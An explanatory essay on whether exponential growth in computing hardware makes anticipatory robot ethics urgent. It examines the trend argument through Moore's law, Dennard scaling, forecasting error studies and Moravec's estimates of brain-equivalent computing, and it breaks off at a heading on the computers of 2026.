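# Hardware trends and the case for urgent anticipatory ethics of robotics

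## Robot ethics and the argument that it cannot wait

Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people design, build and use robots, and when they decide how to treat them. It became a field of its own in the early 2000s, and many of its writers have considered the work urgent from the beginning. They often argue that because computers improve exponentially and robots are becoming cheaper and more numerous, the moral questions should be settled before robots are in every home, street and army. Whether fast progress in hardware makes robot ethics urgent now depends on how quickly computers improve, how far robots improve with them, and whether moral work on machines that nobody has yet built has any value.

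### What counts as a robot

Engineers have no agreed definition of a robot. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) could not find a clear general definition from any major robotics organisation. The International Organization for Standardization had a definition only for industrial arms, which had to be reprogrammable, multipurpose and movable on three or more axes. Lin and colleagues defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts.

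Sensing means that the machine takes in information from its surroundings without somebody typing it in. Acting means that it exerts physical force by moving itself or part of itself. Lin and colleagues used "thinks" to mean that the machine makes at least some decisions without an outside controller. This does not require consciousness, but it requires more than processing data, which most electronic devices do. So a robot is an engineered machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically with some independence from a human operator.

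A remote-controlled toy car has a motor and moves, but the child with the controller makes every decision, so it is not a robot. Lin and colleagues do count the Predator, a US Air Force drone that people flew mostly by remote control, because it made some navigational decisions itself, though none about when to strike. A chatbot composes its own replies, but it is not a robot because it has no sensors on the physical world and cannot push, lift or steer anything. Lin and colleagues ruled out the personal computer for much the same reason. If the chatbot's software controlled a machine with cameras and an arm, the whole assembly could be a robot.

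According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical industrial robot follows a fully specified script, with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning, and factories were installing around 500,000 new ones a year by the late 2010s. On a strict reading of "thinks", many of these machines would not count as robots. Yet the best-known statistics count them, so a sales figure for "robots" and an essay on the ethics of "robots" may concern quite different machines.

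### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, described their subject as the applied ethics that should guide the design, manufacture and use of robots. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in *Robot Ethics*, sorted its issues into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. The field's questions include who pays when a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and whether a care home may leave its residents with a machine for company.

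Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines themselves behave ethically. If a hospital is considering buying a robot that brings patients their medicine, whether to buy it and who answers for a wrong dose are questions of robot ethics, while programming what the robot does when a patient refuses the medicine is machine ethics. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro (2011) distinguished thinking ethically about robots from trying to make robots think ethically, and complained that the debate sometimes blurs the two. His survey also reproduces the abstract of a 2006 paper by Peter Asaro, which lists three things ethics in robotics might mean: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of those who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro wanted a single approach to all three. In the terms used here, the first belongs to machine ethics and the other two to robot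 ethics.

The two subjects are distinct, but a single work can cover both. Lin and colleagues gave one chapter of their Navy report to programming morality into military robots and another to law and responsibility. Their standard for the programming was modest. A robot should commit fewer unlawful acts on the battlefield than human soldiers do, but it need not be ethically infallible. Someone still has to judge whether meeting that standard justifies sending the robot to war, because programming cannot settle that question.

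### How the field began

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He officially proposed it in early 2004 at a symposium in Sanremo attended by engineers, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and theologians. In an interview he and Fiorella Operto gave later, he recalled that the word had until then appeared in no encyclopedia and nowhere on Google (Veruggio and Operto, 2010, in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*). The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who observed the Sanremo debate, found that some roboticists considered their work strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. Others cared about near-term questions such as help for the elderly, or worried about long-term ones such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Also in 2004, the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association,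 set up a technical committee on roboethics, which held a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then paid for a longer meeting in Genoa, from 27 February to 3 March 2006, which produced the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), with contributions from more than fifty people.

Veruggio explained in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper summarising the roadmap, that the contributors had looked about ten years ahead, to developments they could reasonably infer from the robotics of the day. They thought it premature to discuss robot consciousness, free will and emotion, which they only hinted at, and they left aside robots' rights. They focused on the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and considered military robots and implants among the most pressing matters.

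In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) based his first argument for haste on the history of nuclear physics and genetic engineering, without mentioning computer chips. Researchers in both fields, he wrote, had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of dramatic events, and in many countries a shocked public had demanded strict controls or a complete halt. He wanted roboticists to consider the ethics of their work before such events occurred. Growth trends entered the argument in 2006, when Veruggio and Operto opened an article with industry figures showing double-digit growth in many branches of robotics and predicted that the public and governments would soon put the field under ethical scrutiny.

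### Anticipatory ethics and urgency

Anticipatory ethics is the ethical study of a technology while engineers are still developing it, with the aim of shaping it before it is in wide use. Much ethical debate about technology has come later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that serious efforts to control nuclear power, cars and plastics usually began only after they had caused some damage. Veruggio described the alternative as an applied ethics "in real-time", carried out as part of the technology's development (Veruggio, in *Model behaviour*).

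Anticipatory ethics is difficult because nobody knows what the finished technology will be. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) named uncertainty as a major problem for all ethics of this kind. He thought that only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies could overcome it, and he called his own approach "anticipatory technology ethics". In a later survey, *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, Brey (2017) pointed to a number of specific methods but still considered the field to be in many ways in its infancy.

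Even a sound method would not settle when to start. The case for doing robot ethics now depends on distinguishing importance from urgency, which people often confuse. Roughly, importance depends on how much is at stake, and urgency on what people lose by waiting. Choosing a school for a child is important all year, but it becomes urgent in the week before applications close, even though the stakes for the child are the same. If the child can easily change schools later, the deadline matters much less. The ethics of robots could likewise be very important and still not urgent, if the relevant machines are fifty years away or if mistakes about them will be easy to correct.

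Writers on robots have freely called ethical work urgent. Veruggio claimed both "importance and urgency" for a roadmap that postponed questions about robots' own moral standing. Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012), introducing a Birmingham symposium in *The Machine Question*, called it urgent to apply moral philosophy to those postponed questions, including what moral claim an intelligent machine might have. Both may be right, but high stakes alone don't explain why the work could not wait, so each claim needs a further reason.

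### The trend argument

The usual reason given for starting robot ethics now is that robots are coming fast. On a page hosted by Georgia Tech, a writer from the field urges colleagues to manage its critical choices "pro-actively" as the "upcoming robot revolution" approaches. In an article on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin says that scientists, policymakers, industry and the public should start on the dilemmas now, as robots become part of daily life. Short appeals like these omit most of the reasoning, which has five premises when written out in full.

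1. Computing hardware improves exponentially and will go on doing so for long enough to matter.
2. The capability of robots follows computing power.
3. Capable robots will soon be cheap, numerous and in roles where they can do serious harm.
4. Ethical guidance takes a long time to make, and it works better if it exists before robots are widespread.
5. Ethical work done now, while the future is uncertain, is good enough to help and worth what it costs.

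Therefore people should do the ethical work now.

Premise 1 is about exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at a fixed interval, its doubling time. With a doubling time of two years, a computer of a given price would be 32 times as powerful after ten years and about 1,000 times after twenty. The doubling has to last only until robots are good enough for the roles described in premise 3.

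Premise 2 extends the growth in computers to the capability of robots. Capability here means what a robot can do reliably in a real setting, not the speed of its processor or the polish of a demonstration video. The roboticist Hans Moravec relied on such a link when he forecast the intelligence of future robots from the growth of computing power.

Premise 3 combines several claims, since a capable robot may be expensive and a cheap one may be used where it can't hurt anyone. Bill Gates supported part of the premise by comparing robotics to the early personal computer industry, Noel Sharkey by citing falling prices and rising sales, and Lin, Abney and Bekey by surveying the jobs robots were already taking on. In FutureLearn's course text *Ensuring a safe robotic future*, the Responsible Robotics Foundation compared robotics to the internet. It recalled that academics were almost the only people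 online through the 1980s, and that a decade later the network was changing the world in ways few had imagined. It warned that robotics could see a similar rush.

Premise 4 concerns lead time, the time from starting work on an ethical question to having guidance that designers, buyers or courts follow. Its second claim is that early guidance works better than late guidance. David Collingridge's well-known control dilemma complicates this claim, because a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are known. Lin and colleagues made a similar case for early work using a commercial example. They argued that biotech foods met a public backlash that stalled the technology because nobody had dealt with the worries in time, and they feared the same for military robots. They were surprised that the Pentagon's 2007–2032 plan for unmanned systems did not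 contain the word "ethics". They conceded that battlefield robots with real autonomy might be years away, but saw practical value in sorting out the issues sooner.

Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. Someone can accept that robots are coming and that guidance takes a long time to develop, and still doubt that anyone can write it yet. Brey's problem of uncertainty bears on this premise, and so does the fact that the people who study future robots could instead be studying the ones already in use.

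### What the conclusion depends on

Premises 1 and 2, on computing power and what it does for robots, support premise 3, the claim that capable robots will soon be common and in risky roles. Premises 3, 4 and 5 together yield the conclusion. The conclusion can therefore stand without one or both of the hardware premises if premise 3 has some other support.

Robots could become more common even if chips stopped improving and premise 1 failed. Manufacturers could still make existing designs in larger numbers and at lower prices, and armies could still buy them. Lin and colleagues listed two deadlines from the US Congress among the forces behind military robotics: a third of operational deep-strike aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Whether or not those targets were met, a buyer with a mandate and a budget is a reason to expect more robots, and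 this reason does not depend on processor speeds. The sales growth that Veruggio and Operto cited would also be direct evidence that robots are spreading, without any theory about computers.

If chips keep improving but robots do not improve with them, premise 2 is false. Less capable robots may still end up in positions of trust, however. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* raises the possibility that robots that are "crude beasts" will soon make decisions of deep moral importance in factories, on battlefields, in public places and in homes. A defender of premise 3 would then need a weaker sense of "capable", which could mean only good enough for somebody to put them to work, and the harm might come from the robots' incompetence.

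Premise 3 may also be false even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, because a superb robot that costs as much as a helicopter will stay rare. The hardware trend mainly gives the argument a timescale. Without it, a defender of urgency needs other grounds for saying "soon", perhaps orders, prices or government deadlines, and those may point to a different date and a different sort of robot to worry about.

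Premises 4 and 5 have no such substitutes. If a committee could write good rules in a month and impose them on robots already in use, waiting to see which robots arrive would do little harm. If present guesses about future robots are too poor to guide anyone, starting early produces only guidance that will have to be discarded.

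## Exponential improvement in computing and how far it can be projected

A short formula describes the exponential growth that premise 1 of the trend argument assumes. If x₀ is the amount of computing power that a given sum buys today and T is the doubling time, then after t years the same sum buys

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The doubling time is in the exponent, so a small error in it causes a forecast error that grows quickly. Over twenty years, a doubling time of two years gives about 1,000-fold growth, but one of three years gives only about 100-fold. A forecaster who assumes two years when the true figure is three will expect computers about ten times better than the ones that arrive. Over six years, the same mistake leads to an overestimate of only a factor of two. It also shifts dates, because a thousandfold improvement takes thirty years with the longer doubling time and twenty with the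 shorter.

Researchers often report yearly growth instead of doubling times. Growth of 41% a year doubles a quantity every two years, and growth of 26% a year doubles it every three.

### What "Moore's law" refers to

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a processor) on an integrated circuit was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years after 1980, as Ghose (2024) recounts in *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*.

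Moore counted the components on a chip, but people now use "Moore's law" for at least three other trends: computer speed, operations per second per dollar, and operations per second per watt. Sandberg noted in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the law has numerous incompatible versions, and thought operations per second per dollar was perhaps the most relevant.

The four quantities can improve at different rates. A chip with twice as many transistors does not necessarily run a given program twice as fast. Halving the price of a chip doubles computing per dollar but leaves computing per watt unchanged, so it does little to help a battery-powered robot. For about thirty years people could mostly ignore these differences because the four quantities improved together.

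### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Transistor density and energy efficiency improved together because of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM identified in the early 1970s. Each new generation of manufacturing halved the area a transistor took up and the power it used.

The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every length by 30%, the area roughly halves and the capacitance falls by 30%. If they also lower the voltage by 30% and run the clock 43% faster, each transistor's power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half of what it was. So a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, all switching faster, without getting hotter.

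Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on, and some current leaks through it even when it is off. These effects set a minimum power for each transistor, which Dennard's rules had overlooked, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Designers cut the supply voltage by about 15% instead of the 30% the rules called for, as *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports. With the smaller cut, the multiplication above gives 0.72 instead of 0.49. The transistor still takes up half the area, so each square millimetre of chip gives off nearly 50% more heat than in the previous generation.

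*Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2006, while Ghose sees the first signs of trouble in the early 2000s. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes how one manufacturer abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, and how the rest of the industry kept clock speeds between 1 and 6 GHz. Transistor counts kept rising, so later claims that Moore's law still held could be correct about transistors without being correct about clock speed.

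### Parallel and specialised chips

Manufacturers spent the extra transistors on more cores, which are separate processors on one chip that work at the same time. This helps only with work that programmers can divide up. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

A program that is 99% parallel runs at most about 24 times faster on 32 cores, and no number of cores can make it 100 times faster. If only 40% of it is parallel, no number of cores can make it even 1.7 times as fast. These limits come from Amdahl's law, which leaves out the time that cores spend waiting for one another. Ghose constructs an example in which a program slows down once it uses more than 24 cores.

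Heat limits multicore chips too. Engineers can now fit more transistors on a chip than they can run at once, and call those that must stay off "dark silicon". One answer is to fill part of the chip with accelerators, circuits that each do one kind of job very efficiently. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) points out that accelerators suit such a chip because they are idle most of the time anyway. The chips that now train and run AI models are much more specialised. Their designers optimise them for matrix arithmetic, which splits easily into parts that can run in parallel, and their performance has grown faster than that of general-purpose processors.

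Computing continued to improve exponentially after Dennard scaling ended, but no longer for every kind of program. Parallel programs that suit specialised chips have gained much more than programs that must run one step at a time.

### Rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Many of the current figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. Rahman measured individual chips in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers operations per watt, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, covers total sales. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 whole systems from 2019 to 2025.

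| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one AI chip (16-bit arithmetic) | 1.36× | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| Operations per watt, leading AI chips | about 1.4× | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Operations per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
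| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |

The last two rates are so much higher because buyers keep adding chips. Pilz and colleagues found that each year the leading supercomputers had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Each year their hardware cost also rose 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If these trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. Pilz and colleagues thought that the industry could probably find the chips and the money, and that power would be the main constraint. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though it includes about half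 the systems behind the largest training runs.

Confusing these rates leads to very bad forecasts. Over a decade, growth of 2.5-fold a year compounds to nearly 10,000-fold, while growth of 49% a year compounds to about 54-fold. A company training an AI model can benefit from the faster rate as long as funding for bigger installations continues. A robot's onboard computer is limited by the robot's price, weight and battery, so the rates per dollar and per watt are a better guide to how it will improve.

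Even the figure for performance per dollar is less steady than it looks. Epoch AI fitted it to twelve quarters of sales. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth rate runs from 36% to 66%. Over twenty years, the low end would give about a 470-fold improvement and the high end about 25,000-fold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was lower still, at around 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*), which would give about 190-fold over the same period.

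A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the newer figure. Nvidia's GB300, which entered Epoch's sales data in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of just under 50% a year. But this compares only two chips, and Epoch used the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs may not reach.

Total sales grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

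### A trend that people keep going

These rates describe what engineers and investors have done so far, not a law of nature. Sandberg called Moore's law a "self-fulfilling industry prophecy", driven partly by expectation and partly by what firms learn as they produce more. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has a strong reason to fund the research and factories to keep up. This makes the trend more durable than a coincidence, but also dependent on continued investment.

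Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed in 1936 that learning from production drives costs down. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage, say 20%, each time the total number ever made doubles. If production stopped, the improvement would stop too, whereas under Moore's law costs would keep falling every year regardless. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. Chips also improve through new designs, so applying his law to them extends it beyond what he studied.

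The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time, as e^(−at), while cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t leaves cost proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues confirmed in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that the relationship holds closely in real data, because production of nearly every technology they examined has grown roughly exponentially. So we can't tell from decades of falling chip costs whether they would keep falling if demand for chips stopped growing.

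### How well such forecasts have done

To find out which law forecasts best, Nagy and colleagues collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then made "hindcasts" by fitting each of six proposed laws to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with what had happened. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's law in its general form, an exponential fall in cost over time. A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

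The errors were larger for forecasts further ahead. The square root of the error, on a logarithmic scale, typically rose by 2.5% for each additional year. Nagy and colleagues illustrated this with solar electricity for homes, using data up to 2009. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error grew from a factor of two in either direction for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

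*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually go in the same direction and have a similar size, so a forecast is not much more trustworthy when both laws agree on it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the fixed trend line with a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

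y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. With a fixed trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because forecasters expect the cost to return to the line. In a random walk the shock stays, and next year's forecast starts from wherever the cost has got to. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is proportional to

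τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used. The first term comes from shocks piling up, and the second from having misjudged the average rate. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is the larger one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead, each from six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched them once it allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to about eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few of their records were long enough to test this.

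These results are encouraging for trend extrapolation, with two reservations. First, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. Second, they found that faster-improving technologies tend to progress more erratically, so computing hardware, one of the fastest, is also one of the harder to forecast.

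### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

No physical quantity can double for ever, and many sceptics think that an apparent exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the time when the curve is halfway to it. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The S-curve lies below the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 10% it is 10% lower.

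Such a small gap between exponential growth and growth that slows toward a ceiling would be impossible to detect in real data. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the yearly change in the cost of a transistor typically differs from its average by about a quarter. By the time the gap is clear, there is little warning left. A technology that initially doubled every two years goes from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in a little over six years, and by then its growth rate has halved. Clock speed, for example, rose for decades before levelling off in the 2000s.

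Defenders of the trend reply that one technology's ceiling need not limit computing as a whole, because engineers can switch to another technology and begin a new S-curve. A series of such curves can look like one long exponential. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) plotted computing power per unit of cost for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997, from mechanical calculators to computers built with microchips. Growth continued throughout the period and sped up, with the doubling time falling from two years to one year over three decades.

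That record is good evidence that computing has kept improving as several of its technologies were replaced, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of improvement. Moravec's shrinking doubling time, if extended, would be less than a year by now, but Epoch's figure for AI chips, on a somewhat different measure, is 1.7 years. The improvement also does not always reach every user. When clock speeds levelled off, parallel chips took over, but programs that could not run in parallel missed much of the benefit.

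Sandberg fitted S-curves to data on computing power per dollar to estimate how far away the ceiling is. His median estimate left room for another 20 orders of magnitude of improvement, and he gave a 95% chance of at least a further 100,000-fold improvement. These figures are so far apart that the ceiling's location remains very uncertain. Even so, a 100,000-fold improvement would take 33 years at a steady two-year doubling, so on his figures a nearby ceiling is unlikely. His curves don't establish whether the industry will pay to reach the ceiling, or how soon it would get there.

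### The range that premise 1 supports

Farmer and Lafond intended their method to give forecasts with honest margins. For solar panels, they put the chance that the price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level at about 5%. Their figures for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year over a 38-year record, give the following results in the same formula:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
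|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 600 to 820,000 times |

The forecast's margin of error is a factor of ten in either direction after one decade and about 37 after two. It is based partly on past breaks in the trends of other technologies, but it does not cover a permanent halt in chip-making. The central forecast may also be too high for present purposes, because operations per dollar have recently grown more slowly than transistors per dollar did over the historical record.

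Premise 1 therefore supports a range of future computing power, which widens the further ahead one looks, though even the low end is a large improvement. The uncertainty about dates is less serious, because at the trend's pace a tenfold error in computing power shifts the date by between four and five years, and a 37-fold error by about seven. Someone deciding whether to begin ethical work this decade could tolerate errors of that size, provided that the arrival of capable robots depends on computing power.

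## From computing power to what robots can do

A forecast of computing power can be used to predict what robots will be able to do only if robots become more capable as computers become more powerful (premise 2).

Hans Moravec, who had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s, made the most explicit case for the claim. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He then estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain and extrapolated computer prices to predict when that much would be cheap.

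### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a simple step such as adding two numbers. He drew a rough scale from past work on robot vision. A 1 MIPS computer could track a white line in live video, 10 MIPS could follow a patch with a complicated grey pattern, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS to let it find objects in clutter.

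His main historical evidence was that robots hardly improved between 1960 and 1990, when AI programs gained little computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful over those years, but a typical AI program still ran at around 1 MIPS. AI laboratories had started out with some of the largest machines of the day, but made do with older ones when their funding shrank. Later, as prices fell, they gave each researcher a computer instead of buying faster ones. By 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot guided by cameras and a 1 MIPS mainframe, needed five hours to cover 30 metres of obstacle course. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in the same decade robots began to map office corridors and drive across country.

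This is better evidence than two trends rising together, because robots did not improve for as long as their own computers got no faster, even though computers elsewhere were improving rapidly. But algorithms and sensors also improved in the 1990s, and they deserve some of the credit that Moravec gave to faster computers. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described tricks he found in 1992 that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping by a factor of a hundred, equivalent to nearly seven doublings of computer speed. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, reported that a German laser scanner costing about $5,000 had greatly improved robots' two-dimensional maps.

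### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing power to forecast abilities that no program yet had. He derived it from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small part of the image. The retina updates these reports about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

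1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does, matching all of it takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec estimated memory separately. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, stores about one byte, which comes to 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, roughly the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history.

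Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured the fraction, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

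The step from retina to brain is the least secure, and by 2000 Moravec was calling it "a risky extrapolation". The journal that published his 1998 paper also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), in which Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusually optimised, flat structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg's own estimate, based on counting signals between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and took this to mean that Moravec's figure was too low. But scaling by neurons gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is below Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones.

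These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. Computing power would take about 13 years to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest if it doubled every year, and about 27 years if it doubled every two.

### How the forecast moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his expectations had changed over thirty years.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine that would supply them | Expected arrival |
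|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The estimated computing requirement grew a hundredfold, and the predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Some of the delay came from a change in funding assumptions rather than from error. The early dates depended on a government paying for AI as the United States had paid for the Apollo programme or its weapons laboratories, and none did. The later dates depended only on ordinary computers continuing to get cheaper. The last revision scaled by volume instead of by neurons, which raised the requirement tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computer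 prices had begun to fall faster.

Moravec's dates for useful robots slipped faster than his dates for computers. In December 2000 he expected the first "universal robots" perhaps by 2010. They would be as big as people, run on 5,000 MIPS, and be programmable for almost any simple chore. In October 2003 he expected them perhaps by 2020, on 10,000 MIPS. In less than three years, his date had moved back ten years while the computing requirement had only doubled. He was then reporting that computing power doubled every year, so the higher requirement explains one year of the delay and something else must explain the other nine.

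In 2000 Moravec thought that personal computers were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain, and that closing the gap would take two or three more decades. Closing it would take about twenty doublings in computing power, so even the date when hardware would be powerful enough depended heavily on the pace of improvement.

| Doubling time | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2000 |
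|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 2020 |
| Two years | 40 | 2040 |
| Three years | 60 | 2060 |

He was extrapolating the yearly doubling of the 1990s, the fastest pace in his record.

### Whose computer sets the pace

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer progress was supposed to depend on. If it depends on a typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest computer any AI researcher can use, Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but Hanson believed that some had used far more powerful parallel machines.

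Moravec answered that the parallel machines had been of little use. On a 1992 sabbatical he had tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a computer with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. He then tested Hanson's proposal in a small model, in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same. If the cost of computing halves every year, their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million computer, they reach that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error by then.

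That concession weakens the premise because it makes progress depend on people and experiments as well as computers. Hanson pointed out that the model still left out how many trials the work needed and how fast people could do them. If any number of researchers could work together without getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap, and then hire millions of people.

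He also questioned the choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed limited them. They had chosen problems where the obstacle seemed to be the amount of knowledge in a program. Moravec maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor" at the time. He allowed that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as someone giving a few researchers 100 trillion operations a second overnight.

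Two other commentators disagreed about how much remained to be done. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Toruń, thought that besides speed, robots would need the right structure, including ways to represent knowledge, space and time. He recalled that the earlier Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and achieved little. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested that specialised chips had already made the hardware affordable, so human-level AI was "merely" a matter of programming.

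Some years later, a visitor from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, heard both views at the robotics company Willow Garage. The staff said that software was their real bottleneck, and that they never debated whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot. Yet the Foresight Institute's *Moore's Law and Robotics* also describes a vision program there that took 13 seconds per image on a standard processor and handled 60 images a second on a graphics chip. The faster version recognised no more objects than the slower one, but it ran nearly 800 times faster, which took the robot's vision from much slower than a person's to somewhat faster.

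### The computers of 2026

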